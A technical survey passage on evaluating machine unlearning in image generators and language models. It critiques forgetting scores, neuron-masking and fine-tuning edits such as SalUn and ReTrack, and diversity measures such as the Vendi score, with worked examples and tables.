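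*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) also compares unlearned models with retrained ones, but replaces FID with a score called FADE. FADE measures how much less likely each model is to produce the other's pictures. Exact likelihoods take too much computation for diffusion models, so FADE estimates the difference from the two models' noise-prediction errors. For Van Gogh's style, two retrained models differed by only 1.9, while the original model differed from a retrained one by 108. After an ESD edit with perfect forgetting accuracy, the difference from the retrained model rose to 209.

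The pictures suggest why. When prompted with Van Gogh's name, models trained without his style produced a consistent but wrong style, full of browns, blues and wavy backgrounds. The ESD model produced pictures with no particular style, which a developer might be quite happy with. A high FADE shows that a model with perfect forgetting accuracy can behave very differently from a retrained model, but it does not show that the model can still paint like Van Gogh.

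### When the detector is wrong

Forgetting accuracy also depends on the detector's errors. If a share p of the pictures contain cats, the detector finds a share s of those cats, and it wrongly reports a cat in a share f of the other pictures, then

share reported as cats = s · p + f · (1 − p)

Two edited models can both have a forgetting accuracy of 97% even if only one has stopped drawing cats. The first draws small dogs on sofas instead, and a detector trained mostly on indoor cats might label 3% of these pictures as cats because of the background. The second still draws cats in 15% of its pictures, but with distorted faces, and the detector detects only a fifth of them, which is also 3% of all the pictures if it makes no other errors. Retained accuracy has the same weakness, since a classifier might label an empty stretch of sea as a ship.

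The detector's error rates on ordinary photographs are a poor guide here, because an edit can produce pictures unlike any photograph. In one small generator, Selective Amnesia replaced cats with what Huang and colleagues describe as random noise, yet their classifier labelled 14.2% of the pictures as cats. The classifier had no "none of these" option, so it had to assign even noise to one of its ten classes.

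A retrained model helps reveal such errors. When Tiwary and colleagues retrained a GAN on animal faces without dogs, its PUL was only 86%, which means the classifier still labeled images as dogs about 14% as often as before. The remaining data included a wildlife class, and the classifier may have misclassified some of those animals as dogs. An edit that scored 86% on this task would therefore have matched retraining by this measure.

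Another precaution is to use a second detector. Moon and colleagues used a classifier to guide a search for inputs that would make their edited face generator produce a fringe again. Such a search can find pictures that merely fool the classifier, so they measured the result with a second classifier, trained from a different random seed. This guards against errors specific to one network, but does less against errors that both learned from the same photographs, such as a reliance on backgrounds, so someone still has to look at a sample of the edited model's pictures.

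Scores for language models can fail in a similar way. TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, compares how the edited and retrained models rate paraphrased correct answers against wrong ones. Its "forget quality" score is best at 0 and becomes more negative as the two models differ more. Cho and colleagues used gradient ascent to make a Llama model forget 1% of the authors, and the score improved from −20.7 to −5.0. But the edited model still reproduced the original answers word for word when asked about one of those authors. The score fell to −31.1 when Cho and colleagues recalculated it with the original answers instead of the paraphrases.

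## How neuron masks and fine-tuning can tie a model to its retain set

The lookup table is an extreme case, but some edits can push a real generator towards it, mainly those that train on the retain set. Fine-tuning half of a model's weights on a few hundred retained pictures, for example, gives the model a direct way to memorise them. An edit that only switches weights off has no direct way to do this, because it never adjusts the remaining weights to fit those pictures.

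### Switching weights off

ConceptPrune (Chavhan et al.) scores each weight by multiplying its magnitude by the strength of its input signal. It then zeroes the weights that rank near the top for prompts with the target concept and score higher on those prompts than on the same prompts without the concept.

Deng, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Forget-It-All*, extend this idea to several concepts at once. They score the weight that carries input j to output i as

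score = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖ · |cos(X_j, Y_i)|

Here X_j is the input signal across all positions in the image, and Y_i is the output signal. The last factor is near 1 when the two signals share a pattern and near 0 when they are unrelated. A weight therefore scores highly if it is large and its input signal is strong and shares a pattern with the output signal.

A weight that helps to draw everything would also score highly, so Deng and colleagues compare pairs of prompts such as "a golf ball on the table" and "a table". If μ_c and μ_b are a weight's average scores with and without the golf ball, and σ_b is the standard deviation without it, then

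contrast = max(0, μ_c − μ_b − σ_b)

A weight that averages 5 with the ball and 3 without it has a contrast of 1.5 if σ_b is 0.5. If σ_b is 2.5, the contrast is zero, because the difference could be ordinary variation. In the experiments, these averages come from only ten generated samples per concept.

The method then lists the weights whose contrast stays high over the denoising steps. To make the list for golf balls, a weight must rank near the top both among the weights that feed the same output and within its whole layer. The cutoff was the top 0.7% for seven of the ten objects Deng and colleagues tested and the top 3% for the other three.

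Each concept gets its own list of weights, and the edit zeroes every listed weight unless it appears on too many lists. With ten target concepts, a weight on six or more lists is kept, since it probably helps generate images in general. In the experiments on ten kinds of object, the lists contained 207,571 weights, and this rule kept 1,348 of them. The edit zeroes less than 0.3% of the model's weights.

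### What a mask can fit without fine-tuning

ConceptPrune and Forget-It-All both compute their masks with a formula instead of training them. The developer still has to set the cutoffs, which can fit a mask to the prompts they tried. Deng and colleagues recommend a cutoff of about 1% for most objects and 3% when the concept survives the first attempt. They also compared six places in the network to prune, using the same ten objects on which they report their main results. A mask that suits those objects and prompts might work less well on others.

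In one of their checks, using one sample per concept instead of ten raised the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the targets from 1.9% to only 2.7%. The CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 29.56 to 29.49. The neuron scores therefore don't seem to depend much on a handful of pictures, although this check doesn't test the choice of cutoffs.

Other masks come from training. *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (2025) compares finished pictures and backpropagates through every generation step to learn which neurons to switch off. The surviving weights keep their values, so this allows much less freedom than fine-tuning. But the mask is still adapted to the training prompts and can overfit to them.

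The more common danger with zeroing weights is that it damages the model's other outputs. When Deng and colleagues zeroed every listed weight for ten objects, including the shared ones, the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from the original model's 31.4 to 28.3. When they spared the shared weights, it fell to 29.5.

Damage can also be uneven. Deng and colleagues used ConceptPrune to remove five objects at once, then prompted the model for five others. The classifier recognised the others in 52% of pictures, down from 94% for the original model, but the rate was 84% for French horns and 23% for gas pumps. With their own method, the overall rate was 77%. ConceptPrune is a rival method that was not built to remove several concepts at once. The uneven damage cannot come from overfitting to retained pictures, because ConceptPrune did not train on any. More likely, gas pumps depended on weights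 that the edit removed.

### Masks that decide where training happens

SalUn, the method of Fan and colleagues, uses a mask for a different purpose. It first measures the original model's ordinary training error on the forget set and computes the gradient, which says how much a small change in each weight would alter that error. A threshold γ turns the gradients into a mask:

m = 1 if |gradient| ≥ γ, otherwise m = 0

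Fine-tuning then updates only the weights with m = 1. At each step,

new weight = old weight − η · m · g

where η is the step size and g is the gradient of the full objective, which includes both the forget set and the retain set. Fan and colleagues set γ to the median, so half of the weights can change. If four weights had gradients of 0.9, −0.05, −0.6 and 0.1, the median size would be 0.35. The weights with gradients of 0.9 and −0.6 could change, and the other two would stay frozen.

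Fan and colleagues compute SalUn's mask once, before fine-tuning, and keep it fixed rather than learning it. They also tried a variant that learns which weights to change by penalising every departure from the original values, but it did no better.

The choice of mask affects both forgetting and image quality. In a small generator that had to forget aeroplanes, random masks led to noisy pictures and damaged other classes. Allowing 90% of the weights to change removed the aeroplanes but lowered image quality, while allowing only 10% to change did not remove them. A large gradient shows that a weight matters for the target concept, but the same weight may matter just as much for something else.

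The mask also restricts which weights training can change, but not how much each one can change. Training half of a large generator's weights can still change the model a lot, and a small retain set can keep its behavior stable only on what the set's images show.

To remove nudity from Stable Diffusion, Fan and colleagues used a single prompt for both the whole retain set and the replacement for the target. The original model generated 800 pictures from "a photo of a nude person" for the forget set and 800 from "a photo of a person wearing clothes" for the retain set. They then fine-tuned the model for five passes, teaching it to treat the nude prompt as the clothed one.

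Fine-tuning could tie a model to its retain set in two ways. First, the original model drew the 800 clothed people, so it can probably predict the noise added to those pictures fairly well when the edit begins. The retain term should therefore matter most once the forgetting term has disturbed weights that both kinds of picture share. It then repairs the disturbance for clothed people, but nothing in the objective repairs it for horses or bridges. The model would then be overfitted without having memorised any of the pictures. Second, with enough passes over the same pictures, training could fit their individual details, and the model might start to reproduce them.

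### Did SalUn overfit?

Ko, Li and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Boosting Alignment for Post-Unlearning Text-to-Image Generative Models* that SalUn's retained pictures came from a single prompt and that this lack of variety might cause overfitting. They were right about the prompt for the nudity edit, but Fan and colleagues don't describe using a single prompt for their other edits.

In Ko and colleagues' tests, a detector found 598 exposed body parts in the original model's pictures and 3 in its pictures after SalUn. But the SalUn model often produced similar pictures, such as men in front of walls, for both nudity prompts and ordinary prompts. Its average CLIP score on retained test prompts fell from 0.352 to 0.312 (here not multiplied by 100). Ko and colleagues concluded that SalUn's success at forgetting could stem from overfitting.

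The pictures fit that explanation, but the scores don't establish it. Ko and colleagues measured CLIP scores on two sets of retained prompts, one for training and one for testing. An overfitted model should lose more on the test prompts, but SalUn lost more on the training prompts (0.052) than on the test prompts (0.040).

The likely reason is that neither set was SalUn's retain set. Ko and colleagues wrote the training prompts for their own method and ran the older methods with the settings from those methods' original papers, so both sets were probably new to SalUn. SalUn's score on "a photo of a person wearing clothes" is missing. A high score would suggest overfitting, and a low one would suggest general damage.

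A fall in CLIP score doesn't by itself show overfitting, because ESD's score also fell, from 0.352 to 0.329, and ESD has no retain set to overfit. Ko and colleagues also tried SalUn on a medium-sized version of Stable Diffusion 3, a later model with a different architecture. The detector found no exposed body parts, but the CLIP score on test prompts dropped from 0.371 to 0.088. A score that low suggests the pictures had almost no relation to their prompts, which looks more like a broken model than an overfitted one.

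### Small retain sets and narrow ones

Ko and colleagues ran better-controlled experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each edit removed one class. Every method used the same retain set of 450 pictures, 50 from each of the other nine classes, or 1% of the available data. The classifier could also label a picture "random noise", so noisy pictures weren't forced into one of the ten classes.

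Plain fine-tuning on those 450 pictures, with nothing to make the model forget, kept retained accuracy at 79% and FID at 4.3. These were the best results of any method, though the target disappeared from only 21% of its pictures. With SalUn, the target disappeared from 51%, but retained accuracy was 43% and FID was 14.4. So a small retain set did little visible harm by itself, at least in a short run. The harm appeared when training also had to remove something. (Neither score would reveal copying.)

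Ko and colleagues then kept the retain set the same size and changed only its contents. The narrow version had pictures from just the two classes most similar to the target, while the balanced version had equal numbers from each of the nine remaining classes. They repeated this for three targets (planes, birds and dogs) and averaged the results. Every edit in the table removed the target completely.

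| Edit | Retained accuracy, narrow set | Retained accuracy, balanced set | FID, narrow set | FID, balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent plus retained training | 10.6% | 20.1% | 156.0 | 95.3 |
| The same with projected gradients | 20.5% | 46.3% | 131.2 | 47.8 |
| Ko and colleagues' full method | 23.9% | 67.5% | 94.3 | 10.5 |

The balanced retain set did better in every case, and by a very large margin with the full method. This is good evidence that a retain set's coverage matters, not just the number of images in it. It is also evidence against focusing an edit's protection on the concepts most closely related to the target.

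The reason the narrow set did badly is less clear. Retained accuracy covers all nine classes, but the narrow set had pictures of only two. A model that drew those two protected classes perfectly and failed at the other seven would score 2/9, or about 22%, and two of the three narrow results are close to that. The model may have remained good only at the protected classes, but mediocre drawings of all nine could produce the same average. Separate scores for the protected and unprotected classes would have shown which happened.

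The table is also hard to compare with the main experiment. Gradient ascent plus retained training had a retained accuracy of 73% in the main experiment but only 20% in the table, even with the balanced set, so more than the choice of targets must have changed. Ko and colleagues also don't explain what their full method, which includes a step to diversify the retain set, adds when the narrow set limits it to two classes. The safest comparison is between the narrow and balanced results in the same row.

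### More varied prompts and projected gradients

Ko and colleagues' remedy has two parts, the first of which is a more varied retain set. To remove nudity, they asked a language model for activities, places, times of day and moods, and combined these into prompts such as "An excited unclad person shopping in a desert at noon". They deleted "unclad" to get the matching prompt to retain. The original model then generated 800 pictures from the prompts to be forgotten and 800 from those to be retained. When the target was Van Gogh's style, the retained prompts named other painters, some of them invented.

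The other part changes how training combines its two goals. Let g_r be the gradient of the error on retained pictures, and let g_f be the gradient of a forgetting loss that falls as the model gets worse at the target. Ordinary training adds the two gradients and steps in the opposite direction. If they conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative, progress on one goal can undo the other. Ko and colleagues first remove the conflicting part of each:

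g_f′ = g_f − (g_f · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) · g_r

g_r′ = g_r − (g_f · g_r / ‖g_f‖²) · g_f

They then add g_f′ and g_r′. Suppose a model has only two weights, with g_r = (1, 0) and g_f = (−3, 1). The ordinary sum is (−2, 1), and a small step against it increases the retained error by 2 per unit of step size. The projected gradients are g_f′ = (0, 1) and g_r′ = (0.1, 0.3), and their sum is (0.1, 1.3). A small step against this sum reduces the retained error by 0.1 and the forgetting loss by 1 per unit of step size. The ordinary step reduces the forgetting loss by 7, so projection slows forgetting but keeps the error on the retained pictures from rising.

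That protection extends only to the pictures that produced g_r. If they all show a person wearing clothes, the projection prevents damage to pictures of people wearing clothes. It has no information about horses. Only the varied retain set deals directly with overfitting, and the results for the nudity edit agree:

| Model | CLIP score, training prompts | CLIP score, test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.357 | 0.352 |
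| Projected gradients, uniform retain set | 0.330 | 0.320 |
| Ordinary gradients, varied retain set | 0.342 | 0.348 |
| Projected gradients, varied retain set | 0.354 | 0.350 |

On the test prompts, projection with a uniform retain set fell 0.032 short of the original model. The varied set without projection fell only 0.004 short, and adding projection reduced this to 0.002. Projection helped more on the training prompts, where it cut the shortfall from 0.015 to 0.003. One would expect this from a technique that protects the pictures in the retain set.

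The number of retained pictures had a less consistent effect. On test prompts, the full method fell short by 0.013 with 400 pictures, 0.002 with 800, and 0.006 with 1,200. Ko and colleagues also had to rebalance the two goals for the largest set, so size was not the only thing that changed.

These test prompts are fairly easy. Ko and colleagues made sure that they shared no activities, places or moods with the training prompts, but both sets describe a person doing something somewhere, in much the same sentence. With a varied retain set, the model had been trained on that kind of sentence, and with the others it had not. The results show that the method generalises to new combinations within a familiar pattern, which a model trained on one prompt apparently does less well. They do not show how the edits affected images of other subjects, such as bridges.

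### Edits that aim at retained data

Some edits deliberately steer the target concept towards retained data. If a developer relabels "cat" as "dog", getting a dog like those in the retain set from a "cat" prompt is not a sign of a fault. Similarly, SalUn's nudity edit was meant to produce clothed people for nudity prompts, so Ko and colleagues' pictures of men in front of walls are more worrying when the prompt was for something else.

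*ReTrack* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) takes this further by removing particular training images, such as one photograph of a face, rather than a whole concept. It adds noise to the unwanted image, as in ordinary training, but teaches the model to denoise the result into similar images from the remaining data.

The target for the noise prediction follows from the equation that mixes an image with noise. If x_t is a noisy version of the unwanted image and a is a neighbour, the model must predict the noise that would have turned a into x_t:

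ε′ = (x_t − √(ᾱ_t) · a) / √(1 − ᾱ_t)

Suppose each image is a single number, with the unwanted image at 5 and a neighbour at 4. Let √(ᾱ_t) be 0.8 and √(1 − ᾱ_t) be 0.6. With noise of 0.5, the noisy image is x_t = 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 4.3. The original model should predict noise of 0.5, which recovers 5. ReTrack trains it to predict (4.3 − 0.8 × 4) / 0.6, or about 1.83, which recovers 4.

By default, the method uses the ten nearest neighbours and gives each a weight proportional to

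exp(−‖x_t − √(ᾱ_t) · a‖² / 2(1 − ᾱ_t))

If another neighbour were 3, the one at 4 would get about 97% of the weight. Shi and colleagues chose these weights because, with every remaining image in the sum, the best possible prediction would match that of a model trained only on the remaining data. The distant images count for so little that ten neighbours are a reasonable substitute. The full objective also includes ordinary training on the remaining data, with a number λ setting the balance:

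λ · (redirection error) + (1 − λ) · (ordinary training error)

The ordinary training helps preserve image quality. In one experiment, Shi and colleagues started with a generator trained on handwritten digits mixed with a small number of T-shirts. After 50 steps of ReTrack, T-shirts fell from 0.83% of its pictures to none, and FID rose from 1.2 to 2.1. Without the ordinary training, the T-shirts also disappeared, but FID rose to 14.2. Using one neighbour or a thousand instead of ten made almost no difference.

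For faces, Shi and colleagues added moderate noise to an unwanted photograph, had the model reconstruct it, and compared the result with the original using SSCD, a similarity score designed to detect copied images. Over ten photographs, each removed in a separate run, the average similarity fell from 0.88 to 0.41. After ordinary fine-tuning on the remaining faces, it was 0.89.

But they did not measure whether the reconstructions had become copies of the neighbours. The redirection term rewards such copying, especially at low noise, where nearly all the weight can go to one image. FID over 10,000 random faces would barely change as a result. Using SSCD to compare the reconstructions with the ten neighbours as well would show whether ReTrack had replaced one memorised face with another, although some similarity would be normal because the neighbours already resemble the unwanted photograph.

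The Stable Diffusion experiment leaves more untested. For each of 48 captions, Shi and colleagues generated 128 pictures, then put those that closely resembled a known training image in the forget set and the rest in the retain set. Each edit's retain set therefore came from a single caption, and so did the 16 pictures they used to check each stage of the edit. Those checks showed less resemblance to the training image without a serious loss of quality, but they could not show whether the edit had harmed results for other captions or whether the edited model was just reproducing a few of its retained pictures.

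## Measuring how varied the outputs are

The SalUn model that Ko and colleagues tested often produced similar pictures, such as men in front of walls, for different prompts, but the CLIP scores they used could not measure this repetition. Variety scores compare a model's pictures with one another or measure how much of a reference set they cover. Different variety scores can give conflicting results for the same pictures, and all of them can mislead if the models being compared were run under different settings.

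### The average distance between pictures

The simplest score measures the distance between every pair of pictures and takes the average. For N pictures,

mean distance = Σ d(Y_i, Y_j) / (N² − N), summed over all i ≠ j

Researchers usually measure d by comparing features from a trained network rather than pixels, because moving a dog slightly to the left changes most of the pixels. LPIPS, a widely used perceptual distance, takes features from several layers of an image-recognition network and weights them to match people's judgements of which pictures look alike. *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models* (Astolfi, Careil and colleagues, 2024) uses the cosine similarity between features from DreamSim, which combines several image networks. Because this is a similarity rather than a distance, a lower average means more variety.

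The average distance between pictures is not very sensitive to repetition. Suppose the distance is 0 between identical pictures and 1 between any two different ones. A model that draws 1,000 different dogs scores 1. A model that draws only six dogs, equally often, still scores 0.83, because two pictures chosen at random usually show different dogs. With sixty dogs the score is 0.98.

*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) compares models that generate molecules, using 2,500 molecules from each. Average dissimilarity ranked one model among the most varied, even though its output contained clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules. The paper's own score ranked that model last.

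A recent benchmark gives another reason for caution, although it covers text and simulated data, not images. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, built collections of 10,000 items and changed one property at a time: the number of topics, how evenly the items were spread over them, or how different the topics were. They then checked whether 21 scores ranked the collections correctly. On Wikipedia sentences, the average distance did only about half as well as on simulated data, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. With a different network for turning sentences into vectors, however, it did reasonably well on two of the three properties.

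### Recall and coverage

Recall measures variety against a set of real pictures. Astolfi and colleagues define it as the probability that a random real picture falls within the range of the generated ones. The usual way to estimate that range is to draw a ball around each generated picture's features, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest generated neighbour. Recall is the share of real pictures that lie inside at least one ball. Coverage uses balls around the real pictures instead, and measures how many contain a generated picture.

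Recall and coverage can give opposite results when a few outputs are very strange. Suppose a single feature describes each picture and k = 1. The real pictures are at 50, 60 and 70, and the edited model's pictures are at 0, 1 and 2, except for one smeared picture at 100. The smear's nearest generated neighbour is 98 away, so its ball stretches from 2 to 198 and contains all three real pictures, which makes recall 100%. Coverage is 0% because each real picture's ball has a radius of 10 and contains no generated picture. A larger k would not lower recall, because it can only make the balls bigger.

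Recall can also understate variety. If a model outputs only exact copies of six dogs, with more than k copies of each, every ball shrinks to a point. Recall then falls to almost zero, even if the dogs are of quite different breeds.

Both scores need real pictures that show what the model should have drawn. These are easy to find for "dog", but there is no obvious reference for "cat" after an edit has removed cats. Photographs of cats are unsuitable because the edit is meant to produce low recall against them. If a retrained model exists, its outputs can serve as the reference. Otherwise, a score that needs no reference is more useful for target prompts.

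### The Vendi score

The Vendi score needs no reference set. Friedman and Dieng adapted it from ecology, where researchers describe a forest by its effective number of species. A forest with ten equally common species has an effective number of ten. If one species makes up nearly all the trees, the number is close to one.

To calculate the score for n pictures, choose a similarity measure that gives 1 for identical pictures and 0 for wholly dissimilar ones. Put the similarity of every pair into an n × n grid, K, and divide each entry by n. The eigenvalues λ of the resulting matrix are never negative and add up to 1, so they can serve as shares, like the shares of species in a forest. The Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy:

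Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

A zero eigenvalue adds nothing to the sum. Take four pictures that form two identical pairs, such as two copies of a terrier and two copies of a ship. The matrix K/4 is

¼ ¼ 0 0
¼ ¼ 0 0
0 0 ¼ ¼
0 0 ¼ ¼

Multiplying this matrix by the column (1, 1, 0, 0) gives (½, ½, 0, 0), which is half of the original column, so one eigenvalue is ½. The column (0, 0, 1, 1) gives another ½, and the remaining eigenvalues are 0. The entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69, and its exponential is 2. The same calculation works for other sets of four:

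| The four pictures | Eigenvalues of K/4 | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Two different pairs of identical pictures | ½, ½, 0, 0 | 2 |
| All wholly dissimilar | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 4 |
| Three identical, one wholly dissimilar | ¾, ¼, 0, 0 | 1.75 |
| All different, every pair with similarity 0.8 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.80 |

The score is much more sensitive to repetition than the average distance is. If different dogs have a similarity of 0, a model that draws six different dogs scores 6, and one that draws sixty scores 60.

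The last two rows of the table have almost the same score, although one set repeats a picture and the other has four separate pictures that are rather alike. Similarly, Su and colleagues found that none of the 21 scores responded to only one of the three properties. A fall in the Vendi score therefore does not show whether a model draws fewer breeds of dog, mostly one breed, or breeds that look more alike. Someone has to look at the pictures to find out. The Vendi score was still among the better scores in that benchmark. Its average correlation with the correct order was 0.77 on the Wikipedia sentences, compared with 0.88 for the best score, Graph Entropy.

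The Vendi score also depends on the similarity measure. Friedman and Dieng compared features from Inception, the network behind FID, with raw pixels. On pictures of cats, the Inception features separated breeds, while the pixels separated light pictures from dark ones. Features trained to recognise objects might barely capture the repetitive backgrounds that some aggressive edits produce. The score can't exceed the number of pictures, so the original and edited models need samples of the same size.

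One of Friedman and Dieng's experiments shows how the choice of similarity function can change what the score measures. They tested two GANs on images of three handwritten digits, which have 1,000 possible combinations. Both models produced all 1,000, so counting combinations revealed no mode collapse. But their Vendi scores were 747 and 867, compared with 944 for the real data.

Uneven use of the combinations explains little of this, because scores based only on how often each combination appeared were much higher, at 921 and 949. Friedman and Dieng conclude that the Vendi score captures other aspects of diversity. But they calculated similarity from a classifier's probabilities for each picture. If the classifier had given every picture a single label with 100% probability, the two kinds of score would have been equal. The gap must therefore come from digits whose probability was split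 between labels, which may reflect poor quality more than a lack of variety.

### Variety within a prompt and across prompts

A model that always draws the same picture for a given prompt can still produce a varied collection across prompts. Suppose it always draws the same terrier for "dog" and the same ferry for "ship", and the two pictures are wholly dissimilar. Two pictures from each prompt then have a *pooled* Vendi score of 2, but a score of 1 within each prompt. If the original model drew four wholly dissimilar pictures, its scores would be 4 pooled and 2 within each prompt.

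A general rule connects these numbers. If pictures from different prompts are wholly dissimilar and each of m prompts supplies the same number of pictures, then

pooled score = m × geometric mean of the scores within each prompt

With enough prompts, even a completely collapsed model can have a high pooled score. The problem is worst when the evaluation uses only one picture per prompt. A thousand unrelated prompts could then give a pooled score near 1,000 both for the original model and for a model that always produces the same picture for a given prompt.

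Astolfi and colleagues used separate samples for this reason. To measure variety within prompts, they generated ten pictures for each of 5,000 captions and averaged the similarity between pictures with the same caption. To measure it across prompts, they generated one picture for each of 30,000 captions and calculated recall for the whole collection.

Another approach separates the two kinds of variety after pooling. Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Vendi Score*, write the pooled Vendi score as a product, in which one factor reflects the variety of the prompts and the other reflects the variety that the model adds. The model's factor is

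conditional Vendi score = exp[H(K_X ⊙ K_T / n) − H(K_T / n)]

K_X holds the similarities between pictures, K_T holds those between their prompts, and ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. H is the entropy of the eigenvalues, as before. For two pictures from each of two unrelated prompts, H(K_T / 4) is ln 2. If the model repeats one picture per prompt, the first term is also ln 2, and the score is exp(0) = 1. If all four pictures are dissimilar, the first term is ln 4, and the score is 2.

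Jalali and colleagues illustrate the difference with two sets of pictures of a dog and a bird from the image generator DALL·E 3. The first set shows many breeds, generated from similar prompts. The second shows the same dog and bird in many different scenes, which the prompts described. The ordinary Vendi score is higher for the second set, and the conditional score is higher for the first.

The conditional score can be used with one picture per prompt, but only if some prompts resemble one another. With one picture from each of four unrelated prompts, both terms are ln 4, so the score is 1 for any model. Someone testing an edit can choose the prompts, so it is simpler to generate many pictures from each and calculate the ordinary Vendi score prompt by prompt.

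The pooled score is still needed, because a model can keep its variety within each prompt and lose it across prompts. Suppose the original model draws ten dogs on lawns for one prompt and ten dogs on boats for another, and all twenty images are wholly dissimilar. If the edited model draws the same ten dogs on lawns for both prompts, its score within each prompt is still 10, but its pooled score falls from 20 to 10. This may be closer to what Ko and colleagues saw, since the men in front of walls appeared for prompts that had little to do with men or walls.

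For the invented generator that must forget cats, the developer could generate 100 pictures for "cat" and for each retained prompt with both the original and the edited model, using the same 100 seeds. The developer would compare the two models' scores on each prompt, then pool the retained prompts and compare again. "Cat" is left out of the pool because the edited model may be designed to replace every cat with the same dog.

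### Misleading changes in variety

Friedman and Dieng point out that random noise can get a high Vendi score for variety, since one patch of noise need not resemble another. After the Selective Amnesia edit that replaced cats with noise, the prompt "cat" might therefore appear to give more varied results than before. Mild artefacts can also raise the score if they differ from picture to picture.

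For this reason a variety score needs a *fidelity* score beside it, meaning a score for how realistic the pictures are or how well they match the prompt. A common choice is *precision*, which Astolfi and colleagues define as the probability that a random generated picture falls within the range of the real ones. A model that draws one perfect terrier has high precision and almost no variety. Friedman and Dieng report both scores for three generators, which they tested on photographs of cats and of bedrooms:

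| Generator | Precision, cats | Vendi score, cats | Precision, bedrooms | Vendi score, bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | 0.63 | 13.09 | 0.66 | 7.97 |
| StyleGAN2 | 0.58 | 13.55 | 0.59 | 8.76 |
| RQ-VT | 0.53 | 14.91 | 0.60 | 8.48 |
| Real photographs | – | 15.12 | – | 8.99 |

For both subjects, the higher a generator's Vendi score, the lower its precision. ADM also had the highest recall for both, which would normally suggest good variety, but Friedman and Dieng suggest that it may produce many near-duplicates. The other generators' faults may also have raised their Vendi scores. Three generators are too few to decide, but the table shows how unrealistic pictures could make a generator look better when it is judged by Vendi score alone. High variety doesn't always come from faults, since the real photographs have the highest Vendi scores.

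Sampling settings, like the edit itself, can change how varied the outputs are. Astolfi and colleagues found that stronger guidance made pictures more realistic and closer to their prompts but less varied. Filtering, in which the model generates several pictures and a program keeps those that best match the prompt, had the same effect. If a developer discards the edited model's failures before scoring, some of the fall in variety will come from discarding them rather than from the edit.

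The same guidance strength may steer the two models differently, because an edit can change how much the prompt adds to the noise prediction. If fine-tuning makes that contribution larger, guidance will steer the edited model harder. A developer could check for this by repeating the comparison at several strengths, including s = 1 (the ordinary prediction). A fall in variety that appears only at high strengths may come from guidance.

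The original model may also have lacked variety. In Astolfi and colleagues' tests, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 produced more varied images than the later XL models, which were more realistic and followed prompts better. A low score after an edit to an XL model therefore means little without the score from before the edit. Real photographs are a poor baseline, because Friedman and Dieng found that none of the generators they tested matched the variety of its training data. On small images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the best generator scored 24.3 and the photographs scored 43.9.

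### Evidence from language models

Evaluations of language models often use only one answer per question, which the model builds by choosing the most likely next token (a word or word fragment) at each step. A single answer cannot show how varied the model's answers are, and it may miss answers that the edit was supposed to remove. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, sampled 1,024 answers per question instead. They used the number that contained the forgotten information to calculate an upper bound on the chance that the next answer would contain it. If none do, the bound is about 0.45%, with 99% confidence.

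This method was applied to the Llama 2 model edited to forget the Harry Potter novels. Judging by its most likely answers, the model seemed to have forgotten them. But for 38% of the questions, the upper bound was above 10%. With this many samples, that means roughly 8% or more of the answers to each of those questions contained the relevant keyword.

Scholten and colleagues also tried to make the model's answers about forgotten topics less varied, so that repeated sampling would be less likely to reveal anything. They added two terms to an existing unlearning loss:

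loss = unlearning loss + λ_f · (entropy on the forget set) + λ_r · (entropy on the retain set)

Entropy here measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A positive λ_f pushes entropy down on the forget set, while a small negative λ_r pushes it up on the retain set to keep other answers varied.

They tested the effect on the TOFU benchmark with questions about real authors and world facts, none of which the edit had used. They measured diversity as 1 − self-BLEU. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, and self-BLEU applies it to different answers to the same question. The diversity score is 0 if all the answers are identical and 1 if they share none of these sequences.

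Reducing entropy on the forget set also made answers to these unrelated questions less varied. Making λ_r more negative reversed this and made the answers more varied than those of a model edited with the same unlearning loss alone. The added variety probably wasn't nonsense, since TOFU's score for general ability stayed between 0.490 and 0.509, compared with 0.499 for the unlearning loss alone. Because the comparison was with another edited model, it doesn't show whether variety returned to its level before any edit.

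The unlearning loss in that experiment was negative preference optimisation (NPO), a relative of gradient ascent that makes the forget set's answers less likely than they were in the original model. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, used NPO to remove hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity from four language models, with a second term in the loss to preserve other abilities. They compared it with RMU, which replaces the model's internal signals for the forget set with a random pattern. They then measured the entropy of the next token on questions from MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge:

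| Model | Original | After RMU | After NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 3.37 | 3.48 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.56 | 5.81 | 1.26 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.11 | 4.57 | 4.11 |
| Yi-34B | 1.89 | 2.07 | 5.97 |

The exponential of an entropy gives an effective number of choices, as in the Vendi score. If Chen and colleagues used natural logarithms, as is usual, the fall in Zephyr's entropy is equivalent to going from about 29 equally likely tokens to 1.6. NPO can therefore severely narrow a model's outputs on questions unrelated to the edit.

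The results for the other models show why entropy also needs a fidelity score. Yi's entropy tripled, but the rise was a sign of damage. Its answer to one ordinary question was a string of unused placeholder tokens, and its answers to 3,000 MMLU questions shared almost no words with the original model's. Zephyr's entropy was low, but its answers had also broken down, at least in the example that Chen and colleagues print, where it answered a question about economic growth with a few stray words and commas. Its low entropy therefore doesn't mean that it was a healthy model that had only become repetitive.

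The Qwen row may contain an error. All four measures that Chen and colleagues report for the NPO version match the original model's to three decimal places, on both hazardous and ordinary questions. Yet their classifier could distinguish the two models' answers more than 99% of the time.

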